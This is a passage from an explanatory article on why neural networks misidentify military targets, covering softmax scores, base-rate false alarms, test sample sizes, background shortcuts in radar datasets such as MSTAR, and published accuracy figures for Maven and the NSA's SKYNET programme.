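# How neural networks fail at military target identification: unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs, poisoned data and hallucination

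## What a target-identification network does and where errors enter

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and labels objects of military interest, such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, in data from a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar. The task is nearly as old as radar, and wartime operators distinguished bombers from fighters by listening to the returned signal. From the 1990s engineers wrote programs that measured features they had chosen by hand, such as an object's outline or its pattern of bright points. In the 2010s neural networks took over most of this work. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples that people have labelled, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand.

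A target-identification network can be right almost every time on images like its training examples. Its errors on other images have several quite different causes and enter at different points between the sensor and the decision to act, so it helps to follow one image from the sensor to that decision.

### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose an aircraft images a valley with a few vehicles in it. The sensor produces a grid of numbers that measure reflected light for a camera, emitted heat for an infrared sensor, or the strength of returning echoes for a radar. Nearly all of the grid is empty ground, so the system first has to search for possible targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design for radar to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, which proposed it in 1993. A prescreening stage discards ground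 that plainly holds no target and passes on a set of candidate regions. A discrimination stage removes the candidates that are only natural clutter, and a classification stage labels whatever is left. A modern detector often does all of this in one network, locating and labelling each object in the image. A classifier only assigns one label to an image that already contains a single object. If the search drops a region containing a real missile launcher, the later stages never receive that region, so the operator has no score to question.

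Engineers fix the classifier's list of labels before training starts. They collect images of, say, a tank, a truck and a bulldozer, and people attach the right label to each. For every image the network computes one raw number per label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to one:

score of label i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw number for label i, k is the number of labels, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and bulldozer become scores of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. During training, a second formula gives each image a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the correct label's score. In this example, the penalty is 0.17 if the object is a tank and 3.17 if it is a bulldozer. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower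 the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Softmax only compares the labels with one another. Subtracting six from each raw number in the example leaves the scores unchanged, because every term in the fraction shrinks by the same factor. An image that resembles none of the three vehicles can therefore still be labelled a tank at 84.4%, and because the scores must sum to one, the network cannot answer "none of these". Some designs help by adding a "background" label or scoring each label separately, but the network also learns what counts as background from examples. Operators see the top score as the system's confidence, but the formula does not guarantee that answers scored at 84% are right 84% of the time.

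The training penalty depends only on the score the network gives the correct label, so it is the same whether that score comes from the vehicle or the background. If every tank in the training set stands on gravel and every truck on grass, a network that recognises gravel gets as low a penalty as one that recognises tanks.

Next the software compares the top score with a threshold and shows the object on an operator's screen as a target only if the score is above it. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none, and a miss is a real target that the system fails to report. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects examined that the system reports as targets, so 20 reports from 1,000 farm vehicles make a rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also reports more harmless objects. The operator can see and question a false alarm, but a miss never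 appears on the screen.

At least in US practice, the next step is a human decision. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguished discovering a target from nominating it for attack and said that a human, usually a three-star commander, decides on the nominations. For unexpected targets, the process can take less than ten minutes, which leaves little time to ask where a label came from.

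### Radar images and the MSTAR set

Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), whose images are harder for an operator to check by eye than photographs. The radar sends out pulses as its aircraft or satellite moves, and a computer combines the echoes from along the flight path into one image, as sharp as a much longer antenna would produce. SAR works at night and through cloud.

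The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but reading it as one leads to mistakes. Brightness shows how much energy came back to the antenna. Still water and runways reflect the pulse away and look nearly black, grass is grey, and metal and square corners are bright white. Position in the image depends partly on distance from the antenna. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains that the echo from the top of a tall object can arrive before the echo from its base, so the object appears to lie down towards the radar (layover). The ground behind it, which the beam never reaches, is a black shadow containing no information. ICEYE's *Seeing the world through SAR*, a guide from a radar satellite company, includes an airfield where the grass seems to show through an aircraft's wings, because wing and grass were equally far from the antenna and their echoes landed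 in the same pixel. It also includes a train that appears well away from the bridge it was crossing, because motion shifts an object's position in the image.

The image is also covered in speckle, a salt-and-pepper grain caused by random interference among the many small reflections within each cell. Averaging reduces it but also removes detail. According to Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Properties*, a radar can distinguish up to about 100,000 levels of brightness, while the human eye can distinguish about 40 at one time, so an analyst sees a heavily reduced copy of the measurement.

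Telling one tank from another in such images is harder than recognising airports, ships or mountains, which are the examples ICEYE gives when it describes reading the images as "not difficult – just different". At a resolution of 0.3 metres, a hull seven metres long spans about two dozen cells, and Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the echo. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) says that seeing the subtle differences between such images takes a well-trained and experienced eye. An operator without that training cannot reliably check the label against the picture.

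The usual public test for the task is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s. Its ten vehicles are nine Soviet designs, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and a bulldozer. In the standard version of the test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees, then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, a very small change in angle.

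More than half of studies of SAR target recognition still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a larger dataset to replace it. Researchers keep using MSTAR mostly for practical reasons. It includes the raw radar data, which many other datasets leave out, it has fairly even numbers of images for each vehicle, and researchers can compare new methods with three decades of published results. New data are also expensive and often too sensitive to publish. The replacement took nearly two years to make, and its 40 vehicle types are all civilian.

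Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This is the gravel problem in real data: the ground around each vehicle is so alike in the training and test images that a network can identify the vehicle from it. The same type of network scored 98.5% when the surroundings were blanked out instead. A network can therefore score well using either the vehicle or the ground, so the 99% figure alone doesn't show which evidence a given network used.

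### Four causes of wrong answers

Relying on the background does no harm until the background changes and the input no longer resembles the network's training data. This is one of four kinds of failure, and each has a different cause and enters the system at a different point.

| Failure | Cause | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input | The object, scene or sensor setting is of a kind the training data did not represent | At the sensor, during use |
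| Adversarial input | Someone has altered the object, the scene or the image so that the network gives a wrong answer | At the sensor, or between sensor and network, during use |
| Poisoned data | Someone has corrupted the training data so that the trained network misbehaves | During training, though the effect may appear only much later |
| Hallucination | A model presents as fact or observation something that its input and sources do not support | Where a language model describes an image or summarises reports |

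The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places attacks along the same path, with poisoning during training and "evasion", its name for adversarial inputs, after deployment. It omits accidental flaws. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both attacks and accidents, and separates failures caused by an active adversary from those where the system produces an unsafe result without being attacked. Unfamiliar inputs usually belong in the second group. The paper's list of six accidental failures predates the wide use of language models and doesn't include hallucination, but hallucination fits there because a language model can invent a detail without an adversary.

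Intent matters because it changes what a test can establish. Testers can estimate the rate of accidental errors from a large enough sample of realistic images, but an adversary chooses the time and the object. A network that errs by chance on one image in a thousand may err on every image an adversary has prepared, so its accidental error rate does not show how it will perform under attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that altering an input, or contaminating data that a system collects, may involve no unauthorised access in the usual computer-security sense. For example, an army can alter the images a network receives by painting its own tanks.

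The categories overlap. Honest labelling mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues count among the ordinary problems of SAR data, enter at the same point as poisoning and can have a similar effect. A crew that welds a cage over its turret against drones may also unintentionally confuse a network trained on bare turrets. An adversarial pattern or an unfamiliar landscape can either hide a launcher or make a lorry look like one, so an operator cannot tell from a wrong label on the screen what caused it.

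### What the Maven Smart System consists of

Fielded systems wrap other software around the recognition network. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Many of them may never handle a target, because Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

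Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that object detection, classification and tracking are still at Maven's core. Other software gathers some 170 sources of information and matches them to one another, and Shanahan called it "a fair question" how much of this is AI at all. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications among the inputs to a single picture of the battlefield. Maven can also suggest which unit should strike and with what munition. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, was added last, in late 2024, and commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance.

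Palantir's technology chief said in October 2026 that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models, including Claude, and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). This is a supplier's account of its own product. Even if it is right, what testers learned about Claude's hallucinations does not carry over to its successor, while the core image-recognition models may not have changed.

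Unfamiliar, adversarial or poisoned data can each cause a recognition model to attach a wrong label from its list, with a score. A language model can write a fluent sentence about a vehicle that appears in none of the reports it was summarising, because its output is not restricted to a list of labels, and the sentence may have no score. Unlike an image classifier, it is also vulnerable to a kind of adversarial input that NIST calls indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

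An out-of-date database can cause errors even when no neural network is involved. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. According to Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials attributed the strike to human error, and it remains unclear whether AI contributed. A detector that correctly finds a building at those coordinates would not catch this mistake, because the error is in the record of what the building is for. Likewise, an accuracy figure for Maven's detectors does not measure errors in its records or its language model.

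Errors can also pass from one part of the system to another. Klare reports that after a strike, the system can review damage assessments and produce a new list of targets within minutes. A mistake in one round may therefore become an input to the next.

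## Setting the false-alarm requirement and proving it is met

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. When harmless objects such as lorries outnumber targets such as missile launchers by thousands to one, false alarms at that rate can far outnumber the real targets. Whoever sets the error requirement therefore has to start from the base rate and from what people will do when an alarm comes in, and then derive a false-alarm rate for testers to check.

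### Why most alarms about rare targets are false

Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is a missile launcher, and a system catches 95% of launchers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million vehicles, it reports 95 of the 100 launchers. It also reports 1% of the 999,900 harmless vehicles, or 9,999 lorries, buses and tractors. The operator gets 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or 0.94%, are real.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates:

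probability that an alarm is real = h·b / [h·b + f·(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, h the share of real targets caught, and f the false-alarm rate. The calculation may be easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies them by h/f, which is 95, raising them to about 1 to 105. The alarm is strong evidence, but the vehicle is still very probably not a launcher.

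Catching every launcher would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. For an alarm to have a 50% chance of being real, true and false alarms must be equally common, so the false-alarm rate f must be h·b/(1 − b), or about 0.0095%. That allows one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless vehicles, about a hundred times stricter than 1%. The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows exactly and which a crisis can change. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0095%, an alarm is right 91% of the time if one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and 9% of the time if it is one in 100,000.

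Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders on computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers in that field still have no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Most of the machine-learning detectors it covers have rates of around one in a hundred, and only a few reach one in a thousand.

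*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network with high test accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when searching for real military targets. The team searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, an area with 16 known missile sites. They had trained the network on 101 sites elsewhere in China and 404 images of ground without a site, and it averaged 99.4% accuracy on images held back from training. They divided the search area into about 19.7 million overlapping squares. The network flagged 2,079 of these, which merged into 354 candidate sites. The candidates included all 16 real sites, but the other 338 were false, so only 4.5% of the candidates were real.

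The network flagged about 0.011% of the squares, close to the 0.0095% that gives even odds in the launcher example. Most candidates were still wrong because missile sites are far rarer among image squares than one in 10,000. A requirement therefore has to state whether the rate is per square, per vehicle or per whole site, since the same percentage can mean very different numbers of alarms.

Gathering more kinds of data does not automatically solve this. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that compares each person with 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average. About 0.0226% of innocent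 people reach 15, or 226 in a city of a million. The calculation assumes that the indicators are independent. Indicators that tend to occur together, such as visits to two places on the same road, make high counts more common. A second check can cut false alarms sharply if its errors are independent of the first check's, but a long list of indicators that can match by coincidence does not provide such a check.

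### The ROC curve

Changing the threshold trades misses against false alarms. To show this trade-off, testers can plot the share of targets caught against the share of harmless objects reported at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the system reports nothing, to the top right, where it reports everything. If the scores contained no information, the curve would follow the diagonal between those two corners.

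Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. This area is a poor guide when targets are rare. The network of Cannaday and colleagues had an area of 99.995% on its held-back images, yet in the search it produced 21 false candidates for every real site. The area averages performance over all false-alarm rates, but in the launcher example only rates below 0.0095% matter.

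A test guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that the best setting for the mission may not be the "knee" of the curve, the bend where catching more targets starts to produce many more false alarms. It gives the hypothetical case of a chemical-weapons alarm whose developers are rewarded for detecting attacks. They penalise misses heavily in training, so false alarms increase, possibly until nobody can use the system. Penalising both kinds of error does not solve this if the weights differ from those commanders would choose. The guidebook adds that developers generally cannot work out the acceptable limits by themselves.

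### How the costs of error set the threshold

Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, C_M the cost of failing to act on a real target, and p the probability that this particular alarm is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_F, and not acting has an expected cost of p·C_M. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the rule is to act when the probability that the target is real exceeds 50%. In surveillance, acting may only mean sending a drone for a second look. If missing a launcher is 200 times as bad as sending the drone unnecessarily, the drone should go whenever the probability exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. The system whose alarms are right 0.94% of the time meets that threshold. If acting means firing a missile at what may be a bus full of people, and that mistake is 19 times as bad as a miss, the probability has to exceed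 95%.

The cost ratios in this table are illustrative. The last column assumes the launcher example's base rate and a 95% catch rate.

| What the alarm triggers | Cost of false alarm to cost of miss | Probability needed | Highest false-alarm rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look | 1 to 200 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| An action with equal costs of error | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.0095% |
| Weapon release | 19 to 1 | 95% | 0.0005% |

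The false-alarm requirement is 3,800 times stricter for weapon release than for a second look, even with the same sensor and vehicles, so no single threshold can serve both. With a threshold that suits surveillance, the person deciding on a strike would see about 200 false alarms for every real launcher. A threshold strict enough for a strike would probably miss many launchers that deserved a second look.

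A false alarm in surveillance can take very little time to dismiss. In an earlier study that Cannaday and colleagues built on, reviewers went through about 2,100 candidate sites in 42 minutes on average, a little over a second each. Nearly all the candidates were false, but the whole search was still 81 times faster than searching by eye.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually lowers the catch rate too, so the table is optimistic in keeping the catch rate at 95%. Cannaday and colleagues later added networks that looked for parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles. The best version that kept all 16 sites had 39 false candidates. Another cut these to 11 but missed one site, and a third cut them to eight but missed three. The team tried more than 200 combinations and reported the best scores on those same 16 sites, so a search of a new region would probably do somewhat worse.

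The rule also has to hold for each alarm, because an average over all alarms can hide the weak ones. Alarms that barely clear the threshold are usually less likely to be real than those with the highest scores. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile only if the extra alarms themselves satisfy the rule, so the best point on the ROC curve is where its slope equals (1 − b)·C_F / (b·C_M). The knee, if defined as the point where the slope is one, is the right choice in the launcher example only for someone who thinks a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

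### How many clean trials prove a low rate

To check that a system meets the required false-alarm rate, testers can show it harmless vehicles and count the false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − f) = −2.996, so f ≈ 3/n when f is small. Any higher rate would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. If testers see none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

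This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They state the rule for n above 30.

To show a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% or less, testers need 3/0.000095, or about 31,600, trials without a false alarm. The weapon-release requirement in the table needs 600,000. A single false alarm raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 50,000 trials instead of 31,600. Small tests cannot demonstrate rates this low. The held-back results of Cannaday and colleagues work out at one false alarm in 404 harmless images, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

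Even a good system will often fail this test. A system whose true false-alarm rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 31,600 trials without a false alarm, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. But repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. A system exactly at the limit passes one time in 20, so a developer allowed 20 attempts on fresh data has a 64% chance of passing at least once without improving the system. The test plan therefore has to fix the threshold and the number of attempts beforehand.

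Showing that a system also catches at least 95% of launchers, again with 95% confidence, takes 59 independent trials without a miss. An army may not have access to 59 different examples of an opponent's launcher.

The bound is also easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% upper bound, chosen out of caution, may backfire when used in a later decision. After 31,600 clean trials, an analyst might enter 0.0095% in Bayes' rule as the false-alarm rate and tell a commander that an alarm has a 50% chance of being real. The true rate could be far lower and the alarm far more likely to be real, so the cautious figure could lead the commander to dismiss a real threat.

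### Why repeated images are not independent trials

Whether the network mistakes a lorry for a launcher depends largely on the lorry, including its outline and load. If the network gets the first hundred images of one lorry right, it will probably get the next hundred right too, so those add little information. Photographing ten lorries 3,160 times each is a quick way to collect 31,600 images, but in the extreme case where the network gets either all or none of each lorry's images right, the test contains only ten trials. Ten trials without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below 26%.

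Survey statisticians have a formula for errors that are partly correlated. With m images of each vehicle and a correlation of r between their errors, n images are equivalent to roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)·r] independent ones. For 316 vehicles with 100 images each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 31,600 images are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.0095% to about 0.1%. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 images of only ten vehicle types, so its effective sample is much smaller than the image count.

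The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires independent test data to share no instance with the development data, represent real operations, and stay out of the developers' hands. This stops developers from tuning a network to the test. But two photographs of the same lorry are different instances, so a dataset could meet the first requirement with very few vehicles in it. Testers should report how many separate vehicles, places and days the images come from.

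The bound, like any accidental error rate, does not apply when an opponent chooses the inputs. The rule of three assumes that the field has the same mix of vehicles as the test. An opponent who finds an arrangement of pipes and canvas that the network always reports as a launcher can put it on 500 lorries, even if no lorry in the test had it. The manual lists robustness to adversarial inputs separately from accuracy.

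### SKYNET

SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders in mobile-phone records from Pakistan, based on how people travelled and used their phones. It is a real case of searching for something very rare, with published error rates. It used a random forest rather than a neural network. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. The details come from NSA slides of June 2012, *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, which The Intercept published in 2015.

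The analysts had seven known courier phones. They left out one phone at a time, trained the program to tell the remaining six from other phones, and checked whether it could find the one left out. For comparison they used 100,000 random phones and assumed none belonged to a courier. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, its false-alarm rate was 0.18%. When they added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008%.

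They then ran the program on about 55 million phones. A false-alarm rate of 0.18% would produce 99,000 false alarms on that many phones, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, the better version would find 500 of them, and about one in ten of its alarms would be right. For half its alarms to be right, there would have to be 8,800 couriers.

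Both error rates are also uncertain because they rest on so few cases. A rate of 0.008% on 100,000 phones is eight phones, so given chance variation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.016%. The catch rate is much less certain, because three or four successes out of seven are consistent with almost any true rate between 10% and 90%. In a 2016 Ars Technica article, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" and said that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound.

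The article also suggested that thousands of innocent people may have been mislabelled and possibly killed as a result. The slides give good reason to expect mislabelling if anyone used the threshold unchanged, but they do not show that a score led to a strike. They describe the results as preliminary and focus on the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 of which the agency had already selected for surveillance. Such a list might be useful to analysts looking for leads to check, even if most entries were wrong, but using it to decide whom to attack would be indefensible.

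According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also lists his employer. Zaidan often travelled to areas with militant activity to interview insurgents, so his phone could easily have moved like a courier's.

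## Testing on conditions the training data did not cover

A test on 31,600 harmless vehicles puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate only for vehicles, places and weather like those in the test. A launcher that entered service last year, or an old tank under fresh snow, may be an out-of-distribution input. If the launcher is not on the classifier's list, the only right answer is "unknown". The tank is on the list, so the classifier should answer "tank", with "unknown" an acceptable second best.

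### Why the score can be high for an unfamiliar object

Suppose a classifier with the labels tank, truck and bulldozer receives an image of a radar van and computes raw numbers of 8, 2 and 1, in that order. Softmax gives "tank" a score of 99.7%, because exp(8) is about 2,981 while exp(2) and exp(1) add up to only about 10. Softmax leaves no probability for unlisted objects, as Xiao, Li and Wang point out in *OSAD* (2024), so the score means only that "tank" fits far better than "truck" or "bulldozer".

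In the most common kind of network, scores can become more uneven as images become stranger. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If every pixel of an image is multiplied by a growing factor t, the units eventually stop switching on or off. From then on, each raw number changes at a constant rate as t grows, so the gap between the largest and the rest normally keeps growing and the top score approaches 100%. For example, if the raw numbers are 2t, t and 0, the top score is 66.5% at t = 1, 95.0% at t = 3 and 99.3% at t = 5.

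Real images cannot keep changing like this indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum and many systems rescale brightness before the image reaches the network. Not every unfamiliar image therefore gets a high score, but a high score is still no evidence that an image resembles the training data.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The gravel problem is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the object. On MSTAR, the shortcut is the clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of one MSTAR vehicle type often have the same background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that networks can rely on the texture of that clutter. Varying the brightness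 of vehicles relative to the ground reduced this reliance, but large networks still overfitted to the background.

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* also cites an experiment on a classifier that scored 98% on complete images. Its accuracy fell to 27% when the experimenters masked the vehicle, and to 33% when they removed the clutter but kept the vehicle. Blank surroundings are an unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop to 33%. But the network that Shaya trained on images with blank surroundings did well, so a network trained on complete images may not learn to recognize vehicles without the ground around them.

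Liu and colleagues hoped that their newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which covers five scenes, would avoid MSTAR's link between vehicle type and ground. Shaya found the same shortcut in ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle blanked out, a network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

That test used the same five scenes for training and testing. Shaya then trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a city, a factory and woodland.

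| What the network received | Accuracy on new images of the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by eight points, so the background had been causing some of the errors. More than two-thirds of the answers were still wrong. One reason may be that the "vehicle only" images still contained a lot of ground, since Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle's box is only 45 by 45. The vehicles' own echoes also change. Liu and colleagues describe buildings whose radar shadows hide part of a vehicle, and nearby trees whose echoes overlap the vehicle's.

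Training on more radar data did not remove the shortcut. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network trained on about 180,000 radar images before it learned these vehicles. In familiar scenes, it did about as well as the first network on complete images but scored four to six points higher than that network when the vehicle was missing. Its accuracy on the new scenes was 16.8%. Ordinary test scores would not have shown that SARATR-X relied more on the background.

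### Which changes do the most damage

Liu and colleagues ran ten classification methods on their dataset, changing one condition at a time between training and testing.

| Change between training and test | Accuracy across ten methods |
|---|---|
| None (images divided at random) | 76.4–96.4% |
| Simple scenes to complex scenes | 12.9–33.6% |
| Radar looking down at 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 21.8–43.1% |
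| Vehicle seen from one sixth of the compass to the rest | 14.9–29.0% |
| One radar frequency band to another | 60.9–89.2% |
| One polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) to others | 49.0–84.6% |

A new scene or viewing angle reduced accuracy far more than a new frequency or polarisation. The 96.4% in the first row is probably too high, because a random split puts near-identical views of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets. The training sets also differed in size, but a shortage of images cannot explain the sharp drop on new scenes, because Shaya's network trained on the same two simple scenes and scored 96.8% on new images of them.

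Shaya measured the effect of angle more carefully by keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, since each angle then had fewer images.

In practice, an army may have images of its own vehicles from every angle and only a few of an opponent's. To simulate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and ten types at 15 degrees only, then tested it at 60. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the types it had seen at that angle. It identified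 those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so its overall accuracy at 60 degrees would not show how badly it did on the other ten. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications but did not measure the network's confidence scores.

### The 2021 Air Force test and calibration

According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental targeting program's failure in 2021. The program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

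The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Simpson also did not give the number of images. The result is old and comes from an experimental program, so it tells us little about the accuracy of current systems, but it is still worth testing whether a system reports high confidence after the sensor and angle change.

Calibration is the agreement between a system's scores and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort the answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy:

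calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − average score_g|

In this formula, n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total number of answers, and Σ is the sum over the groups. Suppose 600 answers have an average score of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and another 400 have an average score of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. If Simpson's 90% was an average score, the error in the Air Force test was at least 65 percentage points.

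Such an error directly affects the decision. A commander who requires at least a 50% chance that a target is real would act on an answer scored at 90%, even if only a quarter of such answers were right.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common vehicles a score of 10% every time, and picks one at random, is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar images may also become poorly calibrated when conditions change. Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw numbers by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the constant that makes the scores most accurate on a set of test images, which usually resemble the training data. A temperature of 2 would reduce the radar van's "tank" score only from 99.7% to 92.6%.

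### Maven's published accuracy

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to a summary of it, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

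Later accounts of Maven's performance come mostly from a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. In Somalia in 2017, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets.

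In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes how the team responded by gathering more satellite images early in the 2022 invasion and retraining models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find targets. Retraining requires images of the new conditions and people to label them. *Point, click, destroy* says a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 labelled images. It also reports that, long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, the system still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, which would mean 10,000 false detections in a search of 1,000 square kilometres.

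Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on another military test, in which AI working alone had 44% precision, meaning that 44% of its detections were correct. People working alone reached about 85%. People who used the AI's output to decide where to look exceeded 95%, and took about one hour instead of more than five. The 44% is not directly comparable with Maven's 60%, because precision also depends on how common the targets are.

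These figures describe particular models at particular times. No official accuracy figure for the current Maven models seems to be public, and they may be more or less accurate than the older models. The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is more useful to a tester than any single percentage because it shows how far a success rate can fall in a new place.

### How software can detect unfamiliar inputs

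Developers can add a test that refuses to label an image when it looks too unlike the training data. The simplest uses the top softmax score:

maximum softmax score = max(p₁, …, pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the scores of the k labels. The system outputs "unknown" if the highest score is below a threshold. This works when unfamiliar vehicles get low scores for every label, but the system would accept the label it gave the radar van, which scored 99.7%.

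The energy score uses the raw numbers z₁ to zₖ directly:

energy = −ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)]

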